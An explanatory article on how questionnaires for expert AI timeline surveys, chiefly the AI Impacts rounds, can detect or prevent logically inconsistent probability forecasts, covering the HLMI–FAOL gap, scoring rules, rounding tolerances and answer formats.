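# Questionnaire designs that detect or reduce inconsistency in expert AI forecasts

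## What makes a set of AI forecasts inconsistent

Researchers often survey people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast when it might match or outperform people. They ask for dates and probabilities and combine the answers. AI Impacts, a research group, ran one widely cited series of these surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round drew 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that these respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill.

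A person's forecasts are inconsistent when two or more of them together break a rule of logic or probability, even though each may look reasonable alone. For example, a respondent might give an AI milestone a 30% chance of being reached by 2035 but a 20% chance by 2040. The second number cannot be lower than the first, because a milestone reached by 2035 has also been reached by 2040. People with little practice in stating probabilities can easily make such mistakes.

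An inconsistency shows that at least one of a respondent's answers does not express a coherent belief, though the researcher usually cannot tell which. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, as may be true of someone who gives every milestone a 0% chance before 2100. Two people can also disagree without either contradicting themselves.

### Two ways to ask for a date

Few experts would commit to a single year for a distant event. At best, they have a subjective probability distribution over dates. If T is the date of the event, this distribution is the curve P(T ≤ t), which gives the expert's degree of belief that the event will happen by year t. The curve starts low and rises, but it need not reach 100%, because an expert may think the event will never happen.

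A questionnaire can't cover the whole curve, so AI Impacts asks respondents for three points on it. In a fixed-year question, respondents are given a year and estimate the probability that the event happens by then. In a fixed-probability question, they are given a probability and estimate the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. For the survey's main milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), half of the respondents in 2023 gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

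The two formats produce different forecasts, though in principle they should agree because both cover the same curve. In the raw answers listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent to the fixed-probability question put the 50% point for HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent to the fixed-year question gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away in one format and 34 years away in the other.

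The raw answers are a better place to look for contradictions than those fitted curves. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. As Adamczewski points out, a gamma curve can match two points exactly but generally not three, and the respondents typed numbers into text fields without seeing the curve. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98%. The fitted curves also can never fall, so they would hide the contradiction if a respondent gave a lower probability for a later date.

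### The rules

The simplest rule concerns deadlines. A probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later, because anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040:

If s is earlier than t, then P(T ≤ s) ≤ P(T ≤ t).

*Example: a 30% chance of HLMI by 2035 rules out a 20% chance by 2040.*

In the fixed-probability format, the same rule means the 90% year must not come before the 50% year. AI Impacts relies on the deadline rule to interpret its own results. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the survey's lead argues that a 5% chance of human extinction or similar from AI within 100 years means at least a 5% chance of it ever happening.

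A second kind of constraint applies when a question divides the future into outcomes that exclude one another and leave nothing out. Their probabilities must sum to 1:

P(O₁) + P(O₂) + … + P(Oₙ) = 1.

*Example: 50% for a good long-run outcome from AI, 30% for a neutral one and 30% for a bad one make 110%, which is impossible.*

Under the sum rule, each person's probabilities should sum to 100%, but the medians of a group's answers need not. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents gave probabilities for five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean answers sum to 100%, but the medians sum to 75%. This gap does not necessarily mean that any respondent was inconsistent. Suppose three people assign three outcomes probabilities of 80/10/10, 10/80/10 and 10/10/80. Each person's answers sum to 100%, but the median for every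 outcome is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%.

Entailment gives the rule that matters most for what follows. If A cannot happen without B, then B is at least as probable as A:

If A entails B, then P(B) ≥ P(A).

*Example: truck driving is an occupation, so the chance that AI can automate truck driving by 2050 must be at least the chance that it can automate every occupation by 2050.*

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents' answers appear inconsistent at the group level. Some respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Others were asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome, and their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. On a natural reading, the second question covers only some of the cases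 covered by the first, so its probability should not be higher.

The last rule connects conditional and unconditional forecasts. A conditional forecast assumes a stated scenario; an unconditional forecast takes all scenarios into account. The unconditional probability has to equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each scenario is:

P(A) = P(A | S) × P(S) + P(A | not S) × P(not S).

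*Example: a 60% chance of HLMI by 2050 if science proceeds undisturbed, 20% if it does not, and a 75% chance of undisturbed science give 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.50, so the unconditional forecast must be 50%.*

Even without the weights, the rule can expose some inconsistent answers. In this example, an unconditional answer of 70% would be inconsistent because an average cannot be higher than both of the numbers that go into it.

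### Strict rules and soft expectations

All of these rules are strict, meaning that no coherent set of beliefs can break them, whatever the person thinks about AI. A soft expectation usually holds but can reasonably be broken. For example, a survey designer might expect respondents to predict that surgery will be automated later than truck driving, but someone who considers open roads a harder environment than an operating theatre will predict the reverse without contradicting themselves.

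The size of a breach is separate from whether the rule is strict or soft. A respondent whose probabilities for five outcomes sum to 101% has broken a strict rule, but probably through rounding, and the error can be ignored. A respondent who breaks a soft expectation by sixty years may have misread the question, or may know something the designer does not. Treating breaches of soft expectations as errors therefore risks pushing experts toward the designer's own view.

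A harder problem is that a strict rule applies only if respondents read the two questions as the designer intended, as concerning the same events under the same assumptions. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the best-known case in AI forecasting counts as inconsistent only if they did.

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

AI Impacts asks about human-level performance in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

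If an occupation is a complex task, or a bundle of tasks, then HLMI entails FAOL. Machines that can do every task can do all the tasks that make up a surgeon's job, including coordinating the others. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come earlier, since some tasks may belong to no occupation. In the 2023 survey, however, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL only by 2116. It gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

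The same pattern appears in every round. The figures below for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The results of the 2024 round appeared in September 2026, and the figures for that round come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
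| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap also appears in the raw 2023 answers to the fixed-probability questions, so curve fitting does not explain it. In those answers, Adamczewski finds medians of 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years until a 50% chance of FAOL.

AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some respondents and the FAOL question to others. The gap alone therefore convicts no individual of inconsistency.

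The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, introduced the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". The heading fits the group averages, which would be incoherent as one person's beliefs. But the averages don't show that any individual was inconsistent, because no respondent gave both of these answers.

The possible explanations differ in whether one person who gave both answers would be contradicting themselves. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint of the 2023 results, that the relationship between tasks and occupations is open to debate. Some respondents may also have taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction, or may have pictured physical work for occupations but not for tasks. Under any of these readings, the two questions concern different events,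 so the entailment rule no longer shows that the respondent is inconsistent. Question order could also explain the answers. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. If thinking through these cases pushed their FAOL dates back, the answers to the two questions would still conflict, even though respondents had thought harder about one of them.

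The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", while the FAOL question did not, so only the HLMI forecasts are conditional. According to Adamczewski, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 under the original averaging method, by which time HLMI has already passed 50%. By the weighted-average rule, a person who held both curves could reconcile them only by giving undisturbed science a chance of roughly 40% or less, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it seems unlikely that the typical one is. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

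This inconsistency lets readers pick whichever date suits them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Six reported only the HLMI date, one reported both dates, and the other 13 reported neither. Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as different wordings of one question and pooling the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. Pooling produces a single date, but it cannot show whether an individual respondent's beliefs conflict.

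### One respondent who answers both questions

The following invented example shows how one person's answers can contradict each other. In 2026, a respondent who understands an occupation as a bundle of tasks completes a questionnaire that uses the AI Impacts definitions but attaches the same assumption of undisturbed science to both the HLMI and FAOL questions. The HLMI question uses the fixed-probability format, and the FAOL question uses the fixed-year format, asking about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

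| Milestone | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% by 2032 | 50% by 2045 | 90% by 2080 |
| FAOL | 5% by 2036 | 20% by 2046 | 50% by 2076 |

Each row is in order, with probabilities that rise as the years go by. The conflict appears only when the rows meet. The respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045, so by the deadline rule its chance by 2046 is at least 50%. HLMI entails FAOL, so the chance of FAOL by 2046 must also be at least 50%:

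P(FAOL by 2046) ≥ P(HLMI by 2046) ≥ P(HLMI by 2045) = 50%.

The respondent answered 20%, which is at least 30 percentage points too low. Their 5% for 2036 is also too low, since the HLMI answers require at least 10%.

The answer for 2076, by contrast, breaks no strict rule, because 50% is the minimum that the HLMI answers allow. But it is coherent only if the respondent thinks the chance of HLMI stays at 50% from 2045 to 2076 and then jumps to 90% within four years. A straight line between the respondent's own two points would put HLMI at about 85% by 2076. Hardly anyone expects such a jump, so the answer violates a soft expectation, and a careful questionnaire would ask the respondent about it without calling it an error.

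Logic does not determine how to resolve the conflict at 2046. The respondent could raise the FAOL answer, move HLMI later, or do some of each. The respondent may also have been thinking of adoption all along, in which case the wording needs to be clarified before the numbers are revised.

Researchers can address inconsistency before, during, or after the survey. Before the respondent answers, they can point out that HLMI covers every occupation, warn that the answers must be consistent, or choose a format that makes conflicts less likely. During the survey, software can compare the 20% with the earlier 50%, show the respondent what the HLMI answers imply for FAOL, and prompt the respondent to say which number should change. Afterward, the researchers can write to the respondent about the conflict, exclude the answers from the analysis, or ask again in a later round, as in a Delphi survey,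 where anonymous participants see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

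## Overlapping questions that reveal contradictions

The invented respondent's conflict over 2046 was detectable only because the same person answered both questions. Overlapping questions have answers that constrain each other, so a researcher can check them for consistency without knowing what will happen. Questions about two deadlines for the same milestone overlap, and so do a question about all occupations and one about truck drivers. The designer has to make several choices to turn an overlap into a usable check, most of them before anyone answers.

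### Building a check

The designer starts from a rule, which determines the questions to write. For HLMI and FAOL the rule is entailment: at any date, FAOL must be at least as probable as HLMI. The two questions should otherwise match, but the AI Impacts pair doesn't. Besides the differences in assumptions and question order, the last deadline is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, which they kept for consistency. The check still works, since the chance of HLMI within 40 years sets a minimum for FAOL within 50. But it is weaker, because an expert who rates FAOL less likely than HLMI at 40 years can still pass if their FAOL probability rises enough by year 50.

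Using the same format for both questions also helps. If both questions fix the year, the researcher can compare probabilities directly. If both fix the probability, the researcher can compare years, and the 50% year for FAOL must not come after the 50% year for HLMI. Mixed formats usually give only minimums and maximums. In the invented example, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2045 meant that the chance by 2046 was at least 50%, but the exact figure was unknown.

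If one person answers both questions, the designer has to decide how far apart to put them. Respondents who see both on one screen can make their answers agree, so the check measures how well they apply the rule when they can see both questions. If the questions are several pages apart and respondents can't go back, each answer is closer to what they would have given to that question alone. Researchers should therefore separate the questions if they want to know how coherent experts' beliefs are, but they have reason to put them together if they mainly want coherent data. No known AI survey has measured how much the distance matters.

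Finally, the designer sets a tolerance for rounding and chooses how to score the size of a violation. The plan should specify both before data collection. The number of experts counted as inconsistent can depend heavily on the tolerance, and a researcher who has seen the data could pick the tolerance that gives a more striking result.

### Asking one person both questions, or two groups one each

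If everyone answers both questions, the researcher learns who broke the rule, in which direction and by how much. But the first answer can affect the second. Someone who has just given HLMI a 50% chance may raise their FAOL answer to fit, either because they now notice the logic or because they guess that the researcher is looking for contradictions. The second reason is an example of a demand effect, a change in answers caused by what respondents think the researcher wants. Asking both questions can also make answers less consistent, because respondents who see two very similar questions may assume they mean different things and look for a difference.

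Random assignment to one question removes that problem. Neither group has seen the other's question, so a difference between their answers must come from the questions, apart from chance and differences in who completes each one. But the questions can differ in ways that have little to do with the rule. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other improbable events. Comparing two groups can show that wording affected the answers, but not whether anyone would endorse both estimates.

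Random assignment does, however, reveal more than a difference in averages. Since chance decided who got which question, the two groups should hold much the same beliefs. Adamczewski lists the spread of the raw 2023 answers in the fixed-probability format. At least 85% of the people asked about HLMI put its 50% point no more than 50 years away. At least half of those asked about FAOL put its 50% point 70 or more years away. Suppose each person had answered both questions exactly as they would have answered either alone. Then the two shares must overlap:

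85% + 50% − 100% = 35%.

So at least about a third of respondents, give or take sampling error, would have dated FAOL 20 years or more after HLMI. In the fixed-year answers, the mean chance of arrival within 20 years was also higher for HLMI (34.7%) than for FAOL (12.3%). If everyone's beliefs obeyed the entailment rule, the mean for HLMI could not be higher than the mean for FAOL, except by chance.

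This makes it harder to dismiss the gap as disagreement between two groups. It still depends on respondents reading the two questions as the rule requires, including the assumption about undisturbed science. It also doesn't show who is in that third, so nobody can ask them what they meant.

A combined design would keep most of the advantages of each. Everyone would answer both questions, but half would get HLMI first and half would get FAOL first. Researchers could compare the groups' first answers, which the other question could not have influenced, and also check whether each person's two answers are consistent. The difference between FAOL forecasts given before and after the HLMI question would measure how much that question influenced them. No known AI survey has used this design for HLMI and FAOL.

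### Who answered what in the AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, which had 352 respondents. Most got the HLMI question, while a subset got what the paper calls a "logically similar question" about occupations. The 2022 round repeated almost all of the 2016 questions, according to the survey's page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. AI Impacts describes the two groups as different participants.

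None of these three rounds was designed to identify individuals who dated FAOL after HLMI. The 2023 round also couldn't reveal conflicts between a person's fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, because Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one format to minimize confusion. The known difference between the two formats therefore comes from comparing groups of respondents. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also separates answers by format, tabulating one set of researchers' predictions as 269 fixed-date answers and 248 fixed-probability answers.

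AI Impacts fielded the fourth round in December 2024 and analyzed responses from 1,580 people. Portfolio reports that the researchers still consider the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts unexplained, though they think differences in the definitions and questions may account for part of it. Portfolio's account does not describe how the survey assigned the two questions, so it is unclear from the article whether the design changed or whether anyone answered both.

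Respondents answered some overlapping questions, although none was asked about both HLMI and FAOL. Every date question tests the deadline rule because it asks for three points on one curve. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 respondents, or about 7%, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. The share of faulty sets was probably smaller, because most respondents gave several sets, covering four narrow tasks as well as HLMI or the occupations.

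Grace and colleagues treated the falling probabilities as errors, and their data cleaning suggests that some came from misreading the question. Seven of the 196 had also given probabilities for the three deadlines that added up to 100%, apparently because they read "within 10 years", "within 20 years" and "within 50 years" as three separate periods. The deadline check would miss the same mistake in someone who answered 20%, 30% and 50%, because those probabilities rise.

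The FAOL questions also allow a check of each respondent's consistency, because they first ask when four specific occupations, including truck driver and AI researcher, will be automated. FAOL includes the automation of all four, so a respondent who expects FAOL before any of them is being inconsistent. This is a cleaner test than comparing HLMI with FAOL, because the questions share a format, a set of deadlines and a definition of automation. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so it should be possible to count the inconsistencies.

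The 2016 results suggest that the count would not be zero. Grace and colleagues group the occupation forecasts by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. For Asia, the 50% point for automating AI researchers was 109.0 years away, but the 50% point for automating every occupation was only 104.2 years away. If the same people answered both questions, these figures are inconsistent, because "every occupation" includes AI researchers. However, the gap is only about five years in more than a hundred, and curves fitted to each person's answers can cross even when the answers themselves are in order. The figures for Europe and North America were in a consistent order, with full automation coming about 50 and 45 years after the automation of AI researchers.

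In 2023, 2,704 respondents estimated the probability of five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, one of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent was also asked one of three questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of human power. The mean answers were 16.2% and 19.4% for the two questions compared earlier and 14.4% for the one limited to the next 100 years, all higher than the mean of 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome.

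Extinction should count as an extremely bad outcome, so one would expect respondents to give it no higher a probability than "extremely bad." This need not hold, because the impact question assumes that HLMI exists and the extinction questions do not. By the weighted-average rule, a person can coherently give extinction the higher probability only if they think AI is more likely to destroy humanity without HLMI than HLMI is to turn out extremely badly. Some researchers may hold that view, perhaps because they fear weaker systems used by militaries, but it would be surprising if many did.

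Unlike the HLMI and FAOL figures, these means come from largely the same people, split at random among the extinction questions. Since the means differ by five to ten points, some individuals must have given the higher number to extinction. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", and the medians of 5% or 10% support that. The means show that a minority gave extinction far higher probabilities when asked about it directly. The format may be partly responsible, since a person filling five boxes may feel obliged to leave some probability for each.

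The AI Impacts survey could not detect other contradictions, because the related questions went to different people. No one saw more than one of the three extinction questions, so the survey could not show whether an individual gave extinction from loss of control a higher probability than AI-caused extinction in general. Each participant also received only one of three related questions on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI systems speeds up technological progress. The survey therefore could not show whether someone who thought the argument for such an explosion was very likely correct would also give a dramatic speed-up almost no chance. It could detect whether someone thought a speed-up within two years of HLMI was more likely than one within thirty, because the same person was asked about both deadlines.

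### Two surveys with other designs

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They resurveyed some people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey to compare each person's forecasts three years apart. The group's combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. Such comparisons don't reveal contradictions, because a researcher who gave 2050 in 2016 and 2070 in 2019 has changed their mind, which no rule of probability forbids. To reveal a contradiction, linked questions have to capture what a person believes at one time.

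Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used nested thresholds. They surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 about systems able to automate given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of automating 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance of automating 99% within 50 years. Any system that can automate 99% of tasks can also automate 90% of them, so a person contradicts themselves if, at the same probability, they give an earlier date for 99% than for 90%.

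Thresholds like these avoid the argument over whether an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because both questions count the same tasks. The medians are in the right order, but some individuals' answers may not be. Nested thresholds are also an easy test, since most people will see that 99% is harder to reach than 90%. Passing it is weak evidence that the same person would see the connection between tasks and jobs.

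| Survey | Contradictions it could show in one person | Contradictions it could not show in one person |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 and 2022 | A probability that falls as the deadline moves later | FAOL later than HLMI |
| AI Impacts 2023 | Falling probabilities; FAOL before a single occupation; extinction above "extremely bad" (soft) | FAOL later than HLMI; conflicting formats; loss of control above AI-caused extinction in general |
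| AI Impacts 2024 | Not stated in Portfolio's report | Unclear for HLMI and FAOL |
| Zhang and colleagues 2019 | Falling probabilities within one set of answers | A conflict between 2016 and 2019 answers, which may be a change of mind |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues 2018 | 99% of tasks before 90%, where one person dates both | Conflicts between tasks and occupations |

### Scoring a violation

The simplest score for entailment is a probability gap. If A entails B, the score is the amount by which the answer for A exceeds the answer for B, or zero if it does not:

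gap = max(0, P(A) − P(B)).

For the invented respondent, the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points at 2046 and 10 − 5 = 5 points at 2036. Respondents can easily understand this score, but it depends only on the difference in points, so a drop from 50% to 40% counts the same as a drop from 11% to 1%, even though the second is an elevenfold drop.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) propose a different measure of inconsistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They built it to test AI systems that make forecasts, and no known survey of AI experts has used it. It is based on arbitrage, which means profiting without risk from inconsistent prices. If a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, someone who doesn't know the outcomes can still choose other probabilities that are certain to score better. The measure is the size of that guaranteed improvement.

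With the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast p earns ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Write a for the respondent's HLMI probability and b for their FAOL probability, with a higher than b. By 2046, both milestones may have been reached, or neither, or FAOL alone. HLMI without FAOL is impossible. The arbitrageur does best to use a single probability p for both milestones, and to choose it so that the improvement is equal whether both happen or neither does. The guaranteed improvement is then:

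V = −2 ln[√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))].

For the example, a = 0.50 and b = 0.20:

V = −2 ln(0.316 + 0.632) = −2 ln(0.949) ≈ 0.105.

A probability of one third achieves this. If both milestones arrive by 2046, the respondent scores ln(0.50) + ln(0.20) = −2.303 and the arbitrageur scores 2 ln(1/3) = −2.197, a lead of 0.105. The arbitrageur's lead is the same if neither arrives, and about 0.80 if only FAOL arrives. The respondent's answers are incoherent, not just mistaken, because they score worse in every possible outcome.

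The arbitrage score of 0.105 has no everyday meaning, but it can be compared with the scores for other pairs.

| Answer for HLMI | Answer for FAOL | Gap in points | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30 | 0.105 |
| 31% | 1% | 30 | 0.251 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | 0.010 |
| 11% | 1% | 10 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.009 |

The arbitrage score penalizes a gap more heavily when the probabilities are near zero. This suits questions about extinction, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal. The score also applies to any set of linked answers, including outcomes that should sum to 100% and conditional forecasts, whereas the gap needs a separate formula for each rule. However, the score is sensitive to careless rounding of small probabilities. If a respondent gives HLMI a 5% chance and FAOL a 0.4% chance, the score is 0.026. Rounding the 0.4% down to 0% nearly doubles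 the score to 0.051 but barely changes the gap. In the 2023 survey, at least 15% of the people asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years answered 0%. The plain gap is therefore probably better for flagging individual experts, and the arbitrage score for comparing questions or groups.

### Same-person checks among economic forecasters

Economists have run consistency checks on individual experts for longer than AI researchers have. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, participants give a single number for growth or inflation and also spread 100% across a set of ranges, so their two answers can be compared. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that growth will be between 1% and 2%, a 50% chance of 2% to 3%, and a 20% chance of 3% to 4%. The median is then between 2% and 3%, and the mean is between 1.9% and 2.9%, depending on where the probability falls within each range. A single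 forecast of 3.4% would be inconsistent with both.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) used bounds of this kind in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*. Most point predictions were close to the center of the forecaster's own probability distribution. When the two differed, the point prediction tended to be more favorable for the economy. Random errors would have gone in both directions about equally often, so carelessness alone does not explain the pattern.

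In *Explanations of the Inconsistencies in Survey Respondents' Forecasts*, Clements (2010) found that the contradiction arose partly because some forecasters did not update their probabilities as new information arrived, so those answers were older than their single-number forecasts. The single-number forecasts were also more accurate than the centers of the probability distributions, which fits this explanation.

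These findings come from professional economic forecasters predicting quantities that official statistics report within a year or two. AI researchers have less practice at forecasting and get hardly any feedback on dates decades away, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. Asking each forecaster both questions also let Clements investigate which answer was the source of the inconsistency, which the AI Impacts data on HLMI and FAOL cannot settle.

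### False alarms

Rounding can explain some apparent contradictions. The percentiles that Adamczewski lists for HLMI and FAOL are nearly all round numbers, such as 10%, 30% and 50%, or 20, 70 and 200 years. A person who rounds to the nearest 10 points may be off by up to 5 on each answer, so two equal beliefs can appear up to 10 points apart. Rounding errors can also add up. If the probabilities of five outcomes should total 100% and each is rounded to the nearest 5 points, the total can be off by as much as 10 points. For example, beliefs of 22%, 22%, 22%, 22% and 12% become four answers of 20% and one of 10%, which total 90%.

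People also differ in how they round. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) suggests inferring each person's rounding habit from all of their answers, then treating each answer as a range. Someone who uses only multiples of 10 gets a wider tolerance than someone who writes 37%. The method comes from economic surveys of the general population, but it would transfer easily to an AI questionnaire with enough probability questions.

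Answers given as years need a tolerance as well. The invented respondent's 30-point gap at 2046 depends on a 50% chance of HLMI by 2045. If the respondent rounds to the nearest five years, they may mean 2047. Their HLMI answers would then imply only that the chance by 2046 is at least the 10% they gave for 2032, so a 20% chance of FAOL by 2046 would break no strict rule. Their beliefs would still be odd, because the chance of HLMI would have to jump from at most 20% to 50% within a year, but a researcher could no longer call them impossible. The check would have been safer with a FAOL deadline several years after the HLMI date, or with both questions in the same format.

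Data-entry errors can produce far larger false alarms. In the 2023 survey, some respondents who were asked for a number of years entered a calendar year instead, such as 2033 when they meant 10. Grace and colleagues corrected these answers before the analysis, but an automatic check on the raw answers would have flagged a discrepancy of about two thousand years.

Differences in how people read the definitions are harder to correct, because no tolerance can cover them. The FAOL definition describes machines that "carry out the task" of an occupation, which supports reading an occupation as a task. It also requires only that someone could build the machines, whereas HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. Read literally, both features favor an earlier date for FAOL, yet respondents gave a later one. Either many of them held inconsistent beliefs or they did not read the definitions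 literally.

A follow-up question could separate these cases. After both forecasts, the survey might ask: "If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, might some occupation still be impossible to automate?" Respondents who answer no accept that HLMI implies FAOL, so giving FAOL a later date than HLMI would contradict their own view. For those who answer yes, the entailment rule does not apply, and the researcher learns that the wording failed. No known AI survey has added such a question to the HLMI and FAOL pair.

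Rewriting the definitions would remove more of the ambiguity, but the new answers would no longer be comparable with those from earlier rounds. According to the 2022 survey's page, Zhang and colleagues changed so many questions, including the definitions of HLMI, that much of their data is not directly comparable with the other rounds. AI Impacts could preserve comparability by keeping the old questions for most respondents and giving a random subset a matched pair of questions with the same assumptions, deadlines and format.

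## Answer formats and warnings that act during the survey

The checks described so far run on finished answers, but survey software can also address contradictions while the respondent is still answering. It can use a format that prevents respondents from entering a particular contradiction, or it can accept any answer and display a warning when two conflict.

### Formats that rule out a contradiction

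The simplest constraint is a required total. Respondents divide 100% among several outcomes, with a running total on screen, and the software rejects answers that don't add up to 100%. This doesn't check for consistency with other questions. A respondent could put 5% on an extremely bad long-run outcome and still give human extinction a 15% chance on the next page.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks for this kind of allocation in a monthly survey of AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts divided 100% among three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, giving the slow one 28% and the rapid one 23% on average. The paper combines the answers with means because means preserve the 100% total, whereas AI Impacts' medians for the long-run effects of HLMI add up to less than 100%.

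For many other questions, the FRI survey asks for percentiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave 9% as the 25th percentile and 18% as the 50th. Percentiles of any quantity must be in ascending order, so software can enforce this, just as it can for the 10%, 50% and 90% years for HLMI.

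Forecasts also have to rise from one year to the next, but only for events that cannot be undone, such as AI helping to solve a famous mathematical problem. The median expert in the FRI survey put AI's share of US electricity use at 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040, but that share could also fall. An expert who expects it to fall is not being inconsistent, so the survey software should not reject that forecast.

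A survey can ask respondents to distribute tokens among date bins, for example 20 tokens worth 5% each. Their probabilities then always add up to 100%, and the cumulative probability can't fall from one period to the next because no bin can hold fewer than zero tokens. The designer has to include a bin for "later or never", or the format would force everyone to predict that the event will happen.

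The invented respondent from earlier, who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 and FAOL a 20% chance by 2046, could place the tokens like this:

| Milestone | By 2036 | 2037–2046 | 2047–2076 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| FAOL | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Both rows are valid, but they still conflict. By 2046, the HLMI row has 10 tokens and the FAOL row has 4, a gap of 30 percentage points. Twenty tokens are also too coarse for rare events. Each token is worth 5%, so nobody can use them to express a 1% chance of extinction.

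*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities in Internet Surveys* (Delavande and Rohwedder, 2008) asked older Americans, not AI experts, to forecast their Social Security benefits. It randomly assigned them either to place 20 balls as tokens in seven bins or to type percentages. Contradictions made about 20% of the typed answers unusable, while nearly everyone who used the balls gave a usable answer. The two formats performed similarly on other measures.

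The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations, a monthly online survey of US household heads, asks respondents to divide 100% among ten ranges of inflation by typing a percentage for each. If the total isn't 100%, the software asks them to correct it. The survey also asks for inflation as a single number, but the required total doesn't make that number agree with the percentages. The professional economic forecasters showed that people can give a single number that doesn't match their own probabilities.

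Running totals seem to help respondents with the arithmetic. In *Interactive Feedback Can Improve the Quality of Responses in Web Surveys*, Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2005) found that more respondents reached the required total when they could see a running total. On-screen guidance can also make answers more complete. In *The Design of Grids in Web Surveys*, Couper, Tourangeau and colleagues (2013) found that dynamic feedback reduced missing answers when respondents had to fill in a grid of questions. Neither result is much evidence that people's beliefs are coherent, since a person can fill every box and reach 100% with numbers they don't believe.

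### Question trees

In a question tree, respondents give only component probabilities, and the survey calculates the rest. For example, they might give the chance that science proceeds undisturbed, the chance of HLMI by 2050 if it does, and the chance if it doesn't. With the answers from the earlier example (75%, 60% and 20%), the weighted-average rule gives an unconditional forecast of 50%. Respondents never state that number themselves, so it can't conflict with the components.

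This works only if the designer asks for the right components. Suppose the tree instead asks for the unconditional forecast and calculates the chance of HLMI if science is disrupted. A respondent who gives 75% for the unconditional forecast, along with the same 75% for undisturbed science and 60% for HLMI in that case, produces an impossible result:

P(HLMI | disruption) = (0.75 − 0.60 × 0.75) / 0.25 = 1.20.

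The three answers can't all be right if they imply a probability of 120%. A questionnaire can prevent this contradiction by asking for both conditional forecasts, or reveal it by asking for one conditional and one unconditional forecast.

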